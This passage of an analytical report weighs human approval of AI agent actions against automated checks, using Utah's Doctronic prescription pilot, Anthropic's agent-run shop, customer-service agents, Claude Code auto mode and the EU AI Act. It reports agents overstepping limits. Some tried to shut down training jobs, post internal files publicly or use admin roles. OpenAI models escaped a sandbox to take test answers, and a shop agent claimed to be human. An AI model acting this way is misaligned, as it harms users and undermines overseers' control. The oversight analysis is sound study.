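The agent can renew prescriptions for only about 190 listed drugs, and it can't start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. But the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a missed interaction with either could cause serious bleeding.

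A case goes to a physician if there is a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, or signs of a complication, or if the case exceeds a preset complexity threshold. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see a label on every renewal that came from the AI system.

Physician review then falls away in three stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
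- For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's executives have described the stages differently. In January, they told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then a random 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in the second stage. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the rules may have changed since the signing.

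The difference matters for safety. Suppose 1% of renewals are wrong and reviewers recognise every error they see. Reviewing all of the next 1,000 renewals would turn up about ten errors. A 10% sample would turn up one on average, and it would have a 37% chance of finding none:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

#### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, though Utah has since begun an independent evaluation. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician, for example when the patient needed new lab work.

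The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the physician wanted more information on the other 9%, such as a lab result to confirm that the drug was still suitable. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of all the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

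| Per 100 requests | Cases |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first physician agreed | 66 |
| Renewal recommended, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Renewal recommended, neither physician agreed | 2 |
| Passed to a physician, who thought this was right | 19 |
| Passed to a physician, who thought this was too cautious | 9 |

The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so a second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 66 undisputed renewals, they would presumably have questioned some of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, because some disagreement between doctors is normal.

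However, the physicians and the system could agree and both be wrong. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they may not have known that anything was missing. They may also have leaned towards the system's recommendation, as people often do with automated advice. Having some physicians decide without seeing the recommendation would test for this.

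The pilot's 91% is well below the 99.2% agreement with clinicians that Doctronic has advertised. The 99.2% comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, co-written by the company's founders. It measures how often treatment plans matched and does not cover prescription renewals.

Most of the system's errors were on the side of caution. For every 100 requests, it didn't handle about nine that a physician thought it could have, and it recommended about two renewals that neither physician supported. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. It probably can, but approving more borderline cases would probably also mean more wrong approvals, and the earlier agreement rates would no longer apply. Utah's AI office has said it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

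#### Why the pilot has not yet tested autonomy

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in the cases where its system and a physician disagreed. An outside security test found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. The state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of the work of measuring them for later stages.

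A physician authorised every renewal during that time, so the clean record reflects the work of both the agent and the physicians. It can't show what would have happened without the physicians. They were still authorising every renewal in July, when ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

Even a perfect first stage would prove fairly little about rare harms. If 250 patients go through without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because a system with that error rate would have a 5% chance of producing such a run:

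(1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

At a serious error rate of 1.2%, a service that handled 100,000 renewals would make 1,200 serious errors. Another 1,000 patients without an error would lower the upper limit on that rate to about 0.24%. This is a good argument for the full review of the second stage.

The agreement lists the rate of physician agreement as a benchmark but doesn't set the rate Doctronic must reach before review becomes lighter. The Utah Department of Commerce was stricter with Legion's later pilot, requiring more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% and the 97% would both fall short, unless the two pilots define agreement differently. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company and a regulator to justify accepting whatever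 result they get.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They were worried about side effects and drug interactions, and had learned of the pilot only after it started. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Physician review addresses the concern about the first stage but not about later stages. The state has since removed one drug from the list, set up a working group with the board and begun having outsiders validate the company's data.

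Utah has meanwhile kept expanding the programme. By October it covered four companies, and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). If Doctronic reaches the second stage, the state will be able to compare the same agent on the same work before and after physicians stop approving each renewal, which very few other organisations have set themselves up to do.

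### A shop run by an agent

Anthropic gave an agent much more independence, though with much less at stake. In 2025, it and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set prices, chose when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

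The first phase lost money. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business, and listed errors like these:

- It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss.
- It turned down an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sells online for $15.
- It told customers for a while to send payments to an account that didn't exist.
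- It handed out discount codes to almost anyone who asked. After a customer pointed out that nearly all its buyers qualified for the staff discount, it announced an end to discounts and then brought them back within days.

Overnight on March 31, the agent also began insisting it was a person, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never found out exactly what caused this. The episode did no lasting harm, but short tests are unlikely to reveal behaviour that appears only after weeks of continuous running.

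The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes that were then to be sold for less than it had paid. Someone approving that order might have stopped it if they had also seen the selling prices. The discounts are harder to catch this way, because a reviewer might reasonably approve a single discount on a bag of crisps, but small discounts add up when the agent keeps giving them. A monthly review of the accounts would probably catch that kind of error sooner than approving actions one at a time.

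#### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The agent got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed each item's cost. It could also create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

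Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures. Before it answered a request for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Most teams with deployed agents in the interviews had also laid out a workflow in advance, but the interviews gave no evidence that this improved results, whereas Anthropic's report gives some.

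A second change worked less well. Anthropic added another agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the new agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price instead of the part lost to a discount. It denied over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but authorised about eight times as many.

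Seymour Cash acted as an automated action check, and it did badly because it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper agent it supervised and shared its weaknesses. The check in Claude Code also uses a Claude model, but it blocked 89% of dangerous commands. That check looks for actions that are destructive or go beyond what the user asked for, while Seymour Cash had to judge how generous to be, which the shopkeeper was bad at. An organisation that wants one model to supervise another should therefore test the supervisor on the errors the first model tends to make.

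The improvement can't be credited to any single change, because the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of shops all changed over the same months. Customers also behaved differently, as Anthropic's staff grew tired of pestering the agent for deals.

A person also checked every purchase in the second phase, because Anthropic gave the agent no way to make payments itself. This check did not cover the agent's other commitments. The agent was ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of a large quantity of onions, until a member of staff mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. It also tried to hire a colleague as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. In both cases a customer happened to know the law and pointed out the problem. A company that requires approval only for payments would miss commitments like these, and an ordinary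 customer might not speak up.

The agents needed people to make deliveries, stack shelves and help when things went wrong, and an owner would have to count those hours before calling the shop profitable. Still, the second phase was a modest success for a fairly broad agent. It ran most of a business for months with one firm control on spending, and its bad weeks became rare. Anthropic's staff, and later Wall Street Journal reporters, were also trying to trick it, which most shops don't face every day.

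### Customer service without a reviewer

An agent that answers the public is useful mostly because it replies quickly, so it can't easily wait for someone to approve each reply. Companies involve people at other points instead. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, sends sensitive issues such as fraud and safety to people, but doesn't prescribe every step its agents take on other cases. Nobody approves the agents' individual answers, but employees who review support tickets write the instructions for agents that handle simple issues, and engineers review those instructions before they go live.

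Nick Ung of Lyft argues that a tightly scripted agent can't cope with situations its developers didn't foresee. This seems compatible with Anthropic's finding that procedures helped the agent in its shop, because the shop's procedure didn't script every reply. It made the agent look up certain facts before committing itself and left the rest open. Lorica reports no error rates for Lyft's agents, so Ung's argument rests on experience inside the company.

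Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claims for this kind of agent. In February 2024, it announced that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. By Klarna's count, customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting staff again so that customers could always reach a person.

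Klarna changed how easily customers could opt out of dealing with the agent, but it didn't start having people approve the agent's replies, so the episode is weak evidence for human approval. It's better evidence that early figures can look good even when there is a quality problem, which is quite likely given how companies measure customer service.

#### Why a resolution rate can mislead

The usual measure is the resolution rate:

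resolution rate = conversations counted as resolved ÷ all conversations

It is hard to decide what to count as resolved because few customers confirm that their problem is fixed. Companies often assume success if the customer stops replying and doesn't ask for a person, so they also count customers who gave up in frustration.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 conversations. It solves the problem in 600 and hands 150 to a person. In the other 250, the customer gives up. The company would report a resolution rate of 85%, although the agent helped only 60% of the customers.

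Suppose the company hides the button for reaching a person, and 100 of the 150 customers who would have used it give up instead. The reported resolution rate rises to 95%, even though the agent has solved no more problems and 100 more people have left without help. A company that rewards its managers for this rate gives them a reason to hide the button.

Speed has the same weakness, because a customer who gives up may do so quickly. Repeat enquiries are a better measure, since a customer with an unsolved problem often comes back. But this measure misses customers who phone instead of using the chat, dispute the charge with their bank or take their business elsewhere. The most reliable check is to find out whether the problem was solved, for instance whether the refund arrived, and to survey a random sample of customers that includes those who stopped replying.

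This bias tends to favour agents that work alone when resolution rates are compared. A company records a failure to resolve when a human takes over a difficult case, but it may record a success when an agent working alone handles the same case badly.

### Companies that stopped approving each action

Software companies provide the clearest examples of organisations that changed their approval rule for a broad agent and were happy with the result, though these accounts all come from Anthropic, which sells the agent they use. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses Claude Code's auto mode across its research and engineering teams. Its agents work overnight to improve test scores and have pull requests ready for review in the morning. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The Adobe team that maintains pricing and promotional pages uses it for sites covering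 more than 90 countries.

At Nuro and Adobe, engineers still review the finished code, so these companies moved approval from the action to the output.

Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers who adopted auto mode, users produce about 25% more pull requests. This is the closest thing to a measured benefit, but people who choose to let an agent run by itself probably already used it more. The figure also counts all proposed changes, whether or not they worked. An increase of this size is plausible, since waiting for someone to approve each action takes time, but the comparison can't show how much of it comes from auto mode.

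At Gusto, the automated check blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the check is doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. An earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. At that rate, a session with 25 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block:

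1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 0.10

Gusto would have to read through a sample of the blocked actions to learn how many were dangerous.

Anthropic did describe three such actions from its own offices, where auto mode is also the default. In one, an agent tried to shut down about 2,000 running units of software, which would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check stopped all three. These near misses are evidence that capable agents still attempt harmful actions during ordinary work, and they suggest that a broad agent's good record may depend heavily on the check. However, Anthropic picked the examples and didn't say how many similar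 actions got through.

None of these companies has published its rates of harmful actions and faulty changes, or its hours of repair work, from before and after it dropped the prompts. A company that can change the setting centrally, as Garner Health did for everyone, could measure this without much difficulty by switching a random half of its teams first and comparing them with the rest after two months.

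## The arguments over broad autonomous deployment

There are no published before-and-after records from companies that dropped human approval, so the arguments about broad autonomous deployment rest on partial evidence. Several of them depend on numbers that an organisation could measure for itself, such as how often its agent makes errors and how many of those errors its reviewers catch.

### How errors accumulate over a long task

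A common argument against leaving an agent alone for long is arithmetical. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a task needs n steps to go right, the agent completes it with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, the results for 10 and 100 steps are:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Mittal (2026) uses this reasoning in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* to explain why agents that do well on benchmarks disappoint in production. Benchmarks mostly contain short tasks, where the success rate is still high.

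Regular checks can change the picture a lot, if they are good. Suppose someone checks the work after every ten steps. Each block of ten is right 90.4% of the time, and the check catches and repairs 80% of the faulty blocks. The share of blocks that end up right is then:

0.904 + 0.096 × 0.8 ≈ 0.981

With checks, all ten blocks are right about 82% of the time (0.981¹⁰), compared with 37% without them. If the checks catch only 13.6% of faulty blocks, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the figure falls to 42%. This arithmetic supports using effective checks, which can be software tests, but gives little support for having a person click "approve".

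The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, that the agent never corrects itself, and that a check never spoils good work. Real agents can do better or worse than these assumptions imply. A coding agent whose change fails a test can try again, so many of its errors delay the task without making it fail. But an agent that misunderstands the task early may get every later step wrong for the same reason.

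*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. If every step were equally risky, a model's success rate on tasks four times as long would be its short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so it should have completed about 33% of the tasks that were about four times as long. It completed 22%, which suggests that its errors led to more errors. The ten models together averaged 76.3% on the short tasks and 50.5% on the long ones, where the same calculation gives only about 34%. They averaged 52.1% on the very long tasks, and if every step were equally risky, that slight rise could only happen by chance.

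*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the independent compounding of errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

Runs that go wrong often do so early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also give the example of another published run, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

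Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents notice their errors and recover. A language model also did the labelling, and the agent systems are fairly old. But if errors start this early, a check soon after the start is more useful than one at the end. Rewinding the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

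The same formula also supports a more optimistic argument. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in reliability per step allow much longer tasks. The longest task that an agent can complete with success rate s is:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

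Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so error accumulation is a weak argument that agents will never handle long tasks. But the right-hand column shows that a high reliability requirement still limits task length. If an agent gets 99.9% of steps right, an organisation that needs 99% success can delegate about 10 steps to it, compared with 693 for one that accepts 50%.

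*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reaches a similar result using time instead of steps. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute that the task would take a person, doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would then succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. Ord describes the evidence for a constant rate as only suggestive, and the rate isn't constant everywhere. In the July round of the Remote Labor Index, longer freelance jobs were no harder for agents than shorter ones.

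### When approval is worth its cost

Whether a person should approve an action depends on four quantities: the probability p that the action is harmful, the loss L if it goes ahead, the reviewer's catch rate c and the cost r of the review. Approval pays when the loss it prevents on average is greater than its cost:

p × c × L > r

The table's harm rate and costs are invented. It assumes that one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs $10,000, and each review costs $0.50, which is 30 seconds of pay at $60 an hour. The two catch rates come from Anthropic's testers, one overall and the other after 50 or more prompts.

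| Harmful actions (p) | Catch rate (c) | Loss prevented per review | Cost per review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13.6% | $1.36 | $0.50 | Approval pays |
| 0.1% | 5% | $0.50 | $0.50 | Breaks even |
| 0.01% | 13.6% | $0.14 | $0.50 | Approval doesn't pay |

Even a poor reviewer can be worth having when the possible loss is large. But the same reviewer is not worth having if harmful actions are ten times rarer, and few organisations know their own rate to within a factor of ten. Two managers could therefore disagree about whether to require approval only because one thinks the agent errs more often.

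An automated action check makes human approval worth much less. In Anthropic's experiment, adding the person to the check stopped only another 0.57% of the dangerous commands. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a $0.50 review on top of the check pays only when the loss is above about $88,000:

0.50 ÷ (0.001 × 0.0057) ≈ 88,000

The main reason to reserve approval for costly, irreversible actions is that reviewers who check everything get tired and miss more mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm. A mistake would cost $20 for 990 of them and $10,000 for the other ten. The expected loss is about $120, of which $100 comes from the ten. At $0.50 per review, checking all 1,000 actions costs $500, and a tired reviewer who catches 5% of mistakes prevents about $6 of loss. Checking only the ten costs $5, and a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes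 prevents about $14.

With fewer actions to review, the organisation can also spend longer on each one. The reviewers in Microsoft's last study spent about five minutes on each answer and caught 54% of the wrong ones. If people caught harmful actions at the same rate, a five-minute review of a $10,000 action would cost $5 and prevent $5.40 of loss, a smaller net gain than the 30-second review provides. On a $100,000 action it would prevent $54 of loss, and the longer review would clearly be better.

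The formula leaves out the time lost when reviewers refuse harmless actions. It also leaves out attackers, who will try to use the actions they know need no approval. And sorting actions by the harm each could do on its own misses harm that builds up, like the small discounts in Anthropic's shop. Those are good reasons to add spending limits and regular audits, but not to have a person approve every file edit.

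### Whether risk rises with autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people increase as users hand more control to an agent. They examine how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They find that it increases the risks to safety, security and privacy, and expect it to bring both more benefit and more risk for efficiency and a few other values. They favour semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

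Their analysis draws on research, product marketing, industry surveys and case studies. It describes how harm could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The mechanisms are plausible, though. For example, an agent given access to a bank account to make purchases could also drain it. Practitioners make similar points in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne says that access to data, tools and outside systems can greatly increase the damage from a mistake. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it.

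Much of the argument is about scope. Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much of a program the model controls, from choosing between two paths to writing and running new code. They don't rank agents by whether a person approves the actions, so a coding agent that writes and runs new code could reach the top level even if it asks before every command. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a sandbox. Their argument therefore supports restrictions on access more directly than it supports approval prompts.

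Restrictions on access can fail too, even when an agent runs in a sandbox. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test. The models were working on a cybersecurity challenge, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary business agent would do the same.

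It is unclear from incident records whether autonomy itself adds risk, because the large gap in the Agent Incident Registry nearly disappears after adjustment for how cases became public. Mitchell and colleagues instead use a historical comparison from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a strong example of the value of human judgement, but those people had a second source of information, while someone who approves an agent's command often has only the agent's own description of it.

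Mitchell and colleagues respond to a case for full autonomy that is mostly about advanced AI in general. Its supporters hope that such systems could offset human error, bring large economic gains or help with problems like climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over systems that powerful. Neither position helps much in deciding whether a shop's agent should issue refunds by itself.

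### Whether reliability lags behind capability

An agent can become more accurate on average and still be unreliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and also tested the models with reworded instructions and failing tools. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a customer service simulation, and barely on GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as web research.

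One of their measures is outcome consistency, which is the average of this quantity over all tasks, where q is the agent's success rate on repeated attempts at a task:

(2q − 1)²

Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time but differ greatly in consistency. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency score of 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04. An organisation can learn which tasks the first agent fails and give them to people, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

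Some aspects of reliability did improve. Recent models estimated more accurately how likely they were to be right, and they broke fewer rules. When they broke a rule on τ-bench, they most often charged or refunded the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfect model would be, but reply that current models are far from perfect. Consistency can still rise before agents are perfect, since an agent with a 95% chance of success on every task scores 0.81 for consistency, and one with a 99% chance scores 0.96. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index has more than doubled since July. Reliability did lag behind capability in mid-2026, at least on these two benchmarks, but the gap may have narrowed since.

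A good record in one place may also not carry over to another. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the shopkeeping agent that had improved in Anthropic's offices lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The reporters were trying to trick it. Rabanser and colleagues leave such deliberate attacks out of their measures, but an agent that serves the public also has to cope with them.

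Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability as agents gain autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable when it runs on its own. The principle seems right, but how much less reliable an assistant can be depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 54% of them reduces the failure rate from 10% to 4.6%, while one who catches 13.6% reduces it only to 8.6%.

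### Whether human oversight gives false assurance

Green (2022) disputes the assumption, common among critics of autonomy, that human approval is the safe default. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. Agencies can adopt a faulty tool because someone is supposedly watching it, and the front-line operator takes the blame when it fails.

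Green wrote before organisations widely used LLM agents, but the experiments on permission prompts fit the argument well. They don't show that oversight is useless, since a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions still prevents some harm. False assurance does damage when it changes what the organisation does next. Suppose a company requires approval and, feeling safer, gives its agent wider access, so that the agent attempts twice as many harmful actions. The harm that gets through, compared with the original amount, is:

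2 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 1.73

The company would suffer 73% more harm than with the narrower agent and no approval. At this catch rate, an increase of about 16% in harmful actions would cancel the benefit of approval. An automated check can also create false assurance, but if it blocks 89% of harmful actions, the agent would have to attempt about nine times as many before the company was worse off.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would then review that case before the agency could go ahead. A company could apply the evidence requirement by measuring its reviewers' catch rate. Green's argument is a poor reason to remove approval without replacing it, because removing an ineffective overseer doesn't make an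 agent safer.

### What waiting costs

Approval also delays work, and the delay can cost much more than the reviewer's time. An agent that runs overnight may stop at its first prompt and do nothing until morning. If D is the cost of the delay, approval pays only when:

p × c × L > r + D

Suppose, with invented figures, that an outage costs a company $1,000 a minute and an engineer needs five minutes to approve the agent's repair, so the delay costs $5,000. The repair has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the engineer would catch half of the harmful ones. If a bad repair costs $50,000, approval prevents an average loss of $2,500, which is less than the delay costs. If a bad repair destroys data worth $500,000, approval prevents an average loss of $25,000, and the company should wait.

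The argument from delay is therefore strong for urgent work whose mistakes are limited or reversible. It is weaker for most of the agents Pan and colleagues studied, because two-thirds of the respondents could tolerate waiting minutes or longer. A company can also reduce delay without dropping approval, for example by letting the agent do other work while it waits for an answer.

Waiting for approval can also harm people outside the company. A patient whose prescription renewal sits in a physician's queue may run out of medicine, and an insurance claimant may go without treatment. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody files an incident report when an approval arrives late, but a fair comparison has to count them along with the errors a faster agent would make.

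### Accountability and the EU AI Act

Some people want human approval because it identifies someone answerable for each action. A signature shows who accepted the action, but it isn't fair to blame that person if they lacked the information, time or authority to refuse. If a reviewer has eight seconds and sees only the name of a script, whoever set up the process has in effect decided what the agent may do.

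Responsibility for an agent's actions is often spread across several organisations, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the many-hands problem. One company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, and each may know little about what the others have done. The PocketOS deletion involved Anthropic's model, Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and a token that the founder had created. An approval prompt would have added a fifth party without clarifying how the other four should share responsibility.

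Companies also have a reason to require too little human approval. When a company estimates L, it is likely to count only its own losses, but some of the harm falls on others, such as the car-rental firms that lost their bookings. This is one of the better arguments for legal requirements.

#### What Article 14 requires

The best-known requirement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers only high-risk AI systems, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes two routes into that category:

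- The system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess it before sale. Annex I of the Act lists the laws.
- The system's intended use is in one of the areas listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Each system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, spot problems, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context.

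Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control.

None of these rules apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the Annex III areas and August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems already in use before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

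An agent's legal category depends much more on its purpose than on how independently it acts. The law firm Arthur Cox, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines, says that the intended purpose is decisive and that agentic systems are assessed as a whole. According to another summary of the draft, on the legal news site Mondaq, human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status. A company that uses an agent to screen job applicants must therefore follow the rules even if a manager signs off on the results. But a general coding agent with access to a live database would probably fall outside Article 14, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Replit or PocketOS deletions.

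Lawyers and researchers disagree about how well Article 14 suits agents. Gardhouse and colleagues think that its approach fits badly with systems meant to work largely without people. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight arranged before the agent acts can meet the requirements, though it leaves open who should be responsible for it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a company which has people review everything an agent does would comply with the letter of the law but not its purpose. Such a company may not comply even with the letter, because the article requires oversight to be effective. A provider whose reviewers approve 86% of dangerous commands would have trouble showing that its oversight is effective.

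### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Many of these disputes would end if both sides had complete records of what agents did and what reviewers caught. Such records could show how often agents recover from their own errors, whether reviewers do better when prompts are rare and well explained, and whether the newest models have become more consistent. A manager who opposes approval because harmful actions are very rare should change position if they turn out to be ten times more common than expected.

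Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose one arrangement causes 100 mistakes a year that cost $100 each, and another has a 1% chance each year of a single $1 million loss. Both have an expected cost of $10,000 a year. A large company might not care which it gets, but a small one that couldn't survive the $1 million loss would have good reason to choose the first.

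People who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about who may impose it. A developer who turns off approval prompts on a personal project mostly risks their own files. A clinic that removes human approval for prescriptions puts its patients at risk, and although they may gain from faster service, they didn't choose the error rate. Data can help settle the disagreement between Utah's medical licensing board and the state's AI office over drug interactions, but not their disagreement over whether the pilot should have begun before the board knew of it.

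Who should bear the burden of proof is also a matter of judgement. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they would hold back. Anthropic advises against requiring approval for every action and would presumably want evidence before anyone imposed that rule. As long as the evidence is thin, each side can reasonably say the other hasn't proved its case. The amount of proof required should depend on whether a mistake could be undone.
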